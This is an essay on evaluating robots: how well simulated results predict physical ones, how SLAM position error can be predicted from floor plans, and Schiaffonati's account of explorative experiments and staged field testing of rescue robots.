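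Many authors skipped such checks. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, complained in Robohub's *Robot simulators and why I will probably reject your paper* (2014) that every simulation paper he had recently reviewed was flawed. The usual paper proposed an algorithm, tested it in simulation and declared that it worked. Winfield wanted authors to name their simulator and its exact version, provide their code and, if they had written the simulator themselves, explain how they had validated it. He also wanted them to say which robot they were simulating, whether it was real or idealized, and how they had modeled and controlled it. Finally, he asked them to analyze how the simulator's limitations had probably affected the results. He admitted making most of these mistakes himself, including in one of his most cited papers. He makes his students turn off the animation when they show him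 their work, because realistic shadows and reflections make a simulation look more trustworthy than it is.

### The same policy in simulation and on hardware

Recent studies measure the reality gap, the difference between a robot's behavior in simulation and in the physical world, by running the same policy in both. A policy here is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested five policies on a cheap 3D-printed arm and a simulated copy of it. The arm had to put household objects in a bin, place them next to or between other objects, or move them in a given direction. Hickok reproduced 45 simulated layouts on a real table, and each policy tried every layout once in simulation and once on the physical arm. None of the policies had trained on data from the physical setup.

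| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% |

The five policies rank in the same order in both columns. There are 120 possible orders, so this is unlikely to be luck, although the top two were close on the physical arm, with 29 successes against 24. But every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Hickok attributes much of the trouble on the bin tasks to the bin. The real one was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place, which counted as a failure. The simulation's premise about the environment was therefore false. An error like this can raise every simulated score without changing the ranking, because it makes the task easier for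 all the policies.

Some simulators underestimate how often a robot will succeed, so Hickok's advice to read simulated success rates as an upper bound can't be a general rule. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes successfully in every physical trial but in only 34 percent of simulated ones. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that in 8 of 9 comparisons between two policies, the one that did better in simulation also did better on the physical robot, even though simulated and physical success rates differed by 31 percentage points on average.

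Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, came close to testing the environment premise on its own. They simulated the same two-armed robot station twice, changing only the objects and scenery. In the cruder version, they judged sizes by eye, left weight and friction at default values, and used collision shapes that filled in the hollow of a bowl. Two policies each attempted five tasks, 20 times in each version and 20 times on the physical robot. The average error in the simulated scores was 17.5 percentage points in the cruder version and 7.0 in the better one. The better version's scores also correlated more closely with the physical scores (0.90 against 0.51), but ten pairs of task and policy were too few to establish that difference. Because they changed shapes, physics and scenery together, the results don't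 show which change helped. Their employer, Kaedim, makes the better version and paid for the physical trials, though an outside company ran and graded them.

A simulator can also rank policies differently from a real robot. In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), researchers tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a physical robot, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 physical trials. They compared the simulated and physical rankings using Spearman's correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

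VLA-Arena did worst when the researchers altered lighting and image quality. The policy it ranked second came last in the physical trials, and the one it ranked fourth came first. Overall, the rank correlation (ρ) between its ranking and the real one was 0, though it ranked all five policies correctly when only the wording of the instructions changed. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each policy had only five physical trials per task and type of change. SIMPLER scored low even though its developers had reported a strong correlation in 2024, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) recounts. A simulator validated on one set of robots and tasks may need to be validated again for another.

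Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ask when simulation is worth adding to physical trials. They run a few trials in both settings, calculate the average difference in score, and use it to correct the average score from many more simulated runs. This works well only if the difference between the physical score Y and the simulated score f is fairly steady. The variance of that difference is Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2Cov(Y, f). If it is larger than Var(Y), the physical trials alone give a better estimate. When both scores have the same variance, adding simulation helps only if their correlation is above 0.5.

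They tried this on pick-and-place tasks with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials at a time. The correlation was 0.72 for one policy and 0.59 for another, and simulation saved 20 to 25 percent of the physical trials. When they left out the hardest of the second policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved no physical trials. The simulation results distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but did not predict the smaller differences that remained. A high correlation may therefore mean only that the test included some very easy and some very hard cases.

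Adding harder tasks can also lower the correlation. In *X2Real* (2026), it fell from 0.96 for general manipulation to 0.74 when the researchers included three precision tasks. The policy put glasses on a wooden shelf in 70 percent of physical trials but in none of the simulated ones. On another task, it usually succeeded in both settings but in different ways, so similar scores do not guarantee similar behavior.

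Some new simulators do not fit Datteri and Schiaffonati's layers very well because no researcher writes down a theoretical model for them to implement. They are neural networks that learn from video to predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that scores from one of them, RoboWorld, correlated at 0.989 with physical results across eight policies. The 2019 article allows a theoretical model to remain unstated, but engineers can't check whether a program faithfully implements a model that nobody can state. They have to rely mainly on comparing the program's output with physical robots. Hickok cites a study in which such networks often predicted success where the robot had failed.

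Simulation may be least reliable for estimating how often a robot does something dangerous. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three policies in four matched settings, running 30 simulated and 30 physical trials for each policy in each setting. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate at which the policies broke safety rules. This difference may arise partly because software judged the simulated trials, a person judged the physical ones, and the scenes matched only approximately. The simulation did reveal a kind of accident that also happened on the physical arm, in which one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer.

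## Why tests on physical robots remain necessary

Researchers who measure the reality gap can copy a table and the objects on it in software, but a rescue team can't do the same for a building after a gas leak, because nobody knows what the inside looks like now. In *Explorative Experiments*, Schiaffonati (2022) imagines such a team choosing between two groups of mobile robots to search for victims. One group is slow but has long-range sensors and can communicate over long distances. The other is fast but has shorter-range sensors and has to stay closer together to communicate. Schiaffonati holds that the team can't know which group is better until it sends the robots in.

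*Predicting Performance of SLAM Algorithms* (Luperto, Castelli and colleagues, 2021), a position paper that Amigoni co-wrote, gives almost the same example with figures. The slow robots move at up to 0.5 meters per second and have laser scanners that reach 70 meters, while the fast ones move at 2 meters per second and have scanners that reach 15 meters. In a large open hall, a robot that sees r meters to each side and moves at speed v surveys about 2rv square meters per second, so a slow robot surveys about 70 and a fast one about 60. If walls block the view after 5 meters, the slow robot surveys about 5 square meters per second and the fast one about 20. The better choice depends on the layout, which jammed doors and debris may have changed.

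Schiaffonati calls this severe uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that is hard to express even as a probability. She argues that no framework for making such predictions exists "at the moment". She also argues that designers cannot list beforehand everything their model of the environment leaves out, which would remain true whatever researchers learned. If designers have not modeled round obstacles, for example, they can hardly predict what the robot will do when it meets a column, because it may misjudge the column, plan a bad way around it or carry out a good plan badly.

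She also cites a 2015 study by Sünderhauf and colleagues on neural networks that recognize places. Networks trained to categorize scenes did better than networks trained to recognize objects, and she argues that nobody could have predicted this without running the experiments. This example is weaker, because a place is more like a scene than an object, and the comparison needs only a collection of recorded images. It supports testing in general, but not specifically on physical robots. The general complaint dates back at least to 1995, when Gat concluded in *Towards principled experimental study of autonomous mobile robots* that researchers had no adequate basis for predicting how reliable robots would be in environments not engineered for them.

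### From one building to another

Amigoni, Luperto and Schiaffonati (2017), in *Toward generalization of experimental results for autonomous robots*, argue that a robot's performance in one setting gives little information about its performance in others. They blame this largely on test settings that poorly represent the places where people will use the robot. They survey the settings used in a sample of current research and propose ways to overcome this weakness. In *A method for predicting the performance of SLAM algorithms*, a thesis that Amigoni supervised, Castelli (2018) adds that the criticism applies especially to physical experiments, which researchers often run in small, carefully tuned laboratories.

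Castelli describes a study by Turnage that compared three mapping programs in three environments. HectorSLAM made the most accurate maps in two of them and CoreSLAM in the third. A team that had tested only in the third would have chosen CoreSLAM, which made less accurate maps than HectorSLAM in the other two.

Testing in more representative settings is a sensible remedy, but researchers first have to know what makes two buildings alike for a robot. A kindergarten and a small office may look different and still be equally hard to map.

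### Predicting errors from a floor plan

Amigoni's later work partly answers this. In a longer paper also called *Predicting Performance of SLAM Algorithms*, Luperto, Castelli and Amigoni (2021) predicted, before a robot entered a building, how well it would keep track of its position there. SLAM stands for simultaneous localization and mapping.

They used floor plans of 100 buildings, mostly schools, offices and university buildings, ranging from about 100 to over 30,000 square meters. A simulated robot explored each building an average of about 36 times, using a popular SLAM program called GMapping. To score a run, they picked pairs of moments at random and compared the robot's estimate of its movement between them with its actual movement. They then drew lines on each floor plan, keeping as far as possible from the walls, and calculated how far a robot would have to travel along these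 lines to see the whole building.

This distance predicted the average position error well. A straight-line fit accounted for 83 percent of the variation in error between buildings (R² = 0.83), and its predictions were typically off by about 14.5 cm. For a second program, KartoSLAM, the figures were 76 percent and 6.3 cm. Adding other features, such as floor area or the number of rooms, improved the predictions only slightly. So for this purpose, two buildings are alike if a robot has to travel about equally far to explore them. The 83 percent figure is probably higher because the sample mixed very small and very large buildings.

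Luperto and colleagues also tested the predictions on buildings outside the original 100 and on physical robots:

| Place | Robot | Measured position error | Predicted position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freiburg 52 building | Simulated | 0.349 m | 0.286 m |
| Bremen building | Simulated | 0.534 m | 0.469 m |
| Laboratory hall, 9 × 9 m | Physical, with similar sensors | 0.086 m | 0.111 m |
| Industrial hall, 10 × 12 m, empty | Physical, with a narrower view | 0.189 m | 0.128 m |
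| The same hall with furniture | Physical, with a narrower view | 0.267 m | 0.138 m |

The method correctly predicted that Bremen would be harder than Freiburg, although the two buildings have similar layouts. In the laboratory hall, its prediction was off by 2.5 cm, which is 29 percent of the measured error. It did worse on rotation, predicting an error of 0.018 radians when the physical robot's was 0.066. In the industrial hall, the robot's laser scanner covered 80 degrees instead of the simulated robot's 270, and the predictions were much too low. Furniture raised the measured error there by 41 percent but the predicted error by only 8 percent. Luperto and colleagues say that a robot with very different sensors needs a new set of training runs, which the simulator can carry out automatically.

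Both physical tests took place in small halls, much like the settings that Castelli calls poor proxies for real applications. All the evidence about large buildings comes from simulation, so it depends on the simulator modelling them accurately.

Even so, these results seriously weaken the claim that no prediction framework exists, since one now exists for the position error of a single robot in an intact building with a known floor plan. It is fast enough for an emergency because it can analyze a floor plan in less than four minutes on a laptop. Schiaffonati knew of an earlier version of this work and wrote that such attempts were "only at the beginning". The position paper uses the rescue example to argue for more research on prediction, while she uses it to argue for a different kind of experiment.

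Her conclusion still looks right for the rescue team. The position paper assumes that somebody can describe the building before the robot enters, for example from an evacuation map, but such a map does not show where the ceiling has come down. The team may most want to know whether a robot will get stuck, but the researchers discarded any simulated run in which this happened and started another, so the predictions describe only robots that finish exploring. Nobody has yet used the method to compare groups of robots by how quickly they find victims, although nothing seems to rule this out for an intact building.

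A robot can also make predictions once it is inside. Luperto, Ferrara and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Map Completeness in Robot Exploration*, trained a neural network to estimate from a partial map how much of the area the robot has explored and whether the rest is worth exploring. These estimates might help a rescue team decide when to call its robots back, though not which ones to send first.

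### Experiments without a theory

If designers can't predict what a robot will do in a new place, they have to put it there and watch. Schiaffonati thinks that the traditional idea of a controlled experiment fits this activity badly. Schiaffonati proposed the term "explorative experiment" for computing in *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing* (2016), and Amigoni and Schiaffonati defined it for robots. It means a test that investigates what a robot can do, and how it interacts with its environment, in the absence of a proper theory. They give it four features:

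- It tests an artifact against its function. For rescue robots, a tester might count how many of the victims in a building the robots miss in a given time.
- It refines an intervention, meaning knowledge together with the action that the knowledge guides. The aim is to find the intervention's possibilities and limits, not to test a general theory.
- It does not require a sharp distinction between designers and experimenters, so the people who built the robot often test it.
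- The experimenters cannot control all the factors from the beginning. They complete part of the control after they have put the artifact into its environment.

The last feature is the most unusual. The philosopher Peter Kroes describes the traditional experimenter as someone who stands outside the system and controls the independent variables. Suppose instead that a delivery robot keeps clipping a round column in a hospital lobby, and its designers had not considered the shape of obstacles. Now they can place round and square obstacles in its path, vary the lighting, and find out which of these makes the difference. They can control the factor only because they first saw the robot fail in the lobby.

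Amigoni and Schiaffonati chose the word "explorative" to distinguish their idea from the "exploratory" experiments that philosophers had already identified in natural science. Friedrich Steinle (1997) used the latter term in a study of early research on electromagnetism. In these experiments, researchers look for regularities, such as how a magnetic needle turns near a wire, without a well-formed theory or conceptual framework, though their work may still be highly systematic. An explorative experiment, by contrast, concerns something that people made for a purpose, and the experimenters lack a theory mainly because the combination of the robot and its surroundings is too complex.

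Amigoni and Schiaffonati count explorative experiments as what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls directly action-guiding experiments. Such an experiment tests whether an intervention produces an outcome that people want for practical reasons, and the intervention is one they could also use outside the experiment to get that outcome. Hansson's example is a clinical trial of a painkiller, in which the outcome is less pain and the intervention is the treatment. Amigoni and Schiaffonati add the example of testing and tuning a robot that helps an elderly person at home.

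The painkiller example shows that experiments with a practical purpose can still use strict methods. Clinical trials are among the most carefully controlled experiments, with random assignment and a plan that the researchers fix in advance. If robot tests have to be looser, it must be because the environment is unknown, and this reason is weaker for a robot on a laboratory bench than for one in rubble.

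### Eleven prizewinning papers

Amigoni and Schiaffonati's evidence that roboticists already do explorative experiments comes from 11 award-winning papers, which they had earlier sorted by Tedre's five kinds of experiment. They found four explorative purposes in the papers, but admit that the boundaries are fuzzy.

Some researchers wanted to know how a parameter affects the robot. Hoffman and Weinberg (2010), who built a robot that improvises jazz with a person, measured how loud each of its strikers was when activated for different lengths of time. Others wanted to confirm an expectation. Chu and colleagues (2013) taught a robot to describe how objects feel, and a relatively low score supported their belief that it should combine several motions to recognize an object's properties.

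Researchers also ran tests to understand why a robot behaves as it does. Boularias and colleagues (2015) noticed that their outdoor robot found the right goal more easily when it received complex commands, because these were less ambiguous than simple ones. Finally, researchers wanted to find out whether a robot can cope with settings its designers had not planned for. Gemici and Saxena (2014), whose robot handled soft foods, tested it on tofu, which had not been part of its training.

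Amigoni and Schiaffonati quote passages with these purposes from 10 of the 11 papers. That suggests exploration is common, but the sample is small, and prize committees may favor new ideas over careful tests of old ones. The examples also only partly fit the definition. Hoffman and Weinberg varied one factor and measured the result, which looks more like ordinary laboratory control than control completed after deployment. Amigoni and Schiaffonati also note that in most of the papers, the researchers only hint at how they alternated between testing and redesign, and describe only the final successful tests in detail. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence of why researchers ran these tests, but it offers little direct evidence of the repeated refinement that the definition requires.

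Amigoni and Schiaffonati concede that explorative experiments are hard to repeat and reproduce, and that this could make people too optimistic about the results. For example, suppose a robot's designers test 20 versions of its software five times each, and every version succeeds half the time. A given version has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding all five times, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47 percent. If one does and the designers publish only its results, they will report a perfect score for a robot that fails half the time.

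They can guard against this by freezing the chosen version and testing it again, preferably with testers who did not build it. They also need enough runs. In *Improving Repeatability of Experiments by Automatic Evaluation of SLAM Algorithms* (2018), Amigoni, Castelli and Luperto used simulation to generate many test runs automatically. In the floor-plan study, Luperto and colleagues started with ten runs per building, measured how much the results varied, calculated how many runs they needed, and repeated the calculation until they had enough. Testers of physical robots could use the same rule, although each run would take much more time and effort.

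Another objection concerns the purpose of these experiments. Schiaffonati writes in 2022 that their goal "is not epistemic" (not to gain knowledge), and adds in a footnote that their epistemic component is not primary. Yet in the same article she presents them as the way to learn how robots behave in the real world. Hansson's definition resolves most of the contradiction, because he calls an experiment epistemic when it aims at information about how the natural world works. Learning that a robot grazes round columns gives its designers a different kind of knowledge, and they need good evidence for it whatever they intend to do with it.

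### Exploring in software

It is less clear whether a simulation could be an explorative experiment. Designers can run their own robot's software in a simulator, compare the result with the intended function, and improve the design without testing any theory, so a simulation can have three of the four features. Schiaffonati (2017) refers to an explorative approach in computer simulations and finds the same approach already in use in computing. In a borderline case from the survey, Fasola and Mataric (2013) tested their software on maps that physical robots had made of real environments, and Amigoni and Schiaffonati count this as an explorative test of generality.

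The fourth feature is the problem for simulations. A simulator can surprise designers, as when simulated robots jam a doorway, but it cannot expose them to a factor that nobody has programmed. If all its obstacles have straight sides, the robot will never clip a round column, and its designers will have no chance to bring that factor under control. A simulation can therefore be explorative in the weak sense that it explores the consequences of a model, but it cannot complete the control of an experiment on a physical robot, because the robot is not yet in its environment. Maps recorded by real robots, like those in Fasola and Mataric's test, again fall somewhere in between.

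### From the laboratory to the disaster

Schiaffonati concludes that engineers should introduce autonomous robots gradually, watch what happens and improve the design as they go. She prefers this to anticipation alone, which fails when people have little experience of a technology, and to strict precaution, which could stop development. She takes her ethical framework from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who drew up 16 conditions for experiments with new technologies in society. Several of these conditions affect the order of tests.

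One condition for a justified field test is that there is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. For rescue robots, Schiaffonati takes this to mean that engineers should test in laboratories and other controlled environments before they go to a real disaster. By the same reasoning, they should first learn what they can from simulation and floor-plan predictions. Better predictions would then change which field tests are justified, since nobody should expose victims to a robot to learn something that could have been calculated.

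Another condition is to increase the scale deliberately. Schiaffonati suggests starting in smaller buildings without victims and moving on to larger areas with victims in varied conditions. Throughout, people must monitor the robot and be able to stop it, for instance with a large red button. Trained operators can cope with unexpected risks better than victims can, which is a reason to let operators work with the robot first. Engineers should also keep the early tests flexible, because switching to flying robots becomes very expensive once a team has committed to wheels.

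This order limits the harm from a wrong prediction, but it does not solve the problem of generalization. Each stage differs from the next, so success in a small empty building is only partial evidence about a large one with people in it. Schiaffonati does not specify how well a robot must do before it moves on. If a robot completes 30 independent runs without a dangerous error, its true rate of such errors could still be almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). To move to the next stage, a team needs many more runs and some reason to believe that the next building will not be harder than the last.
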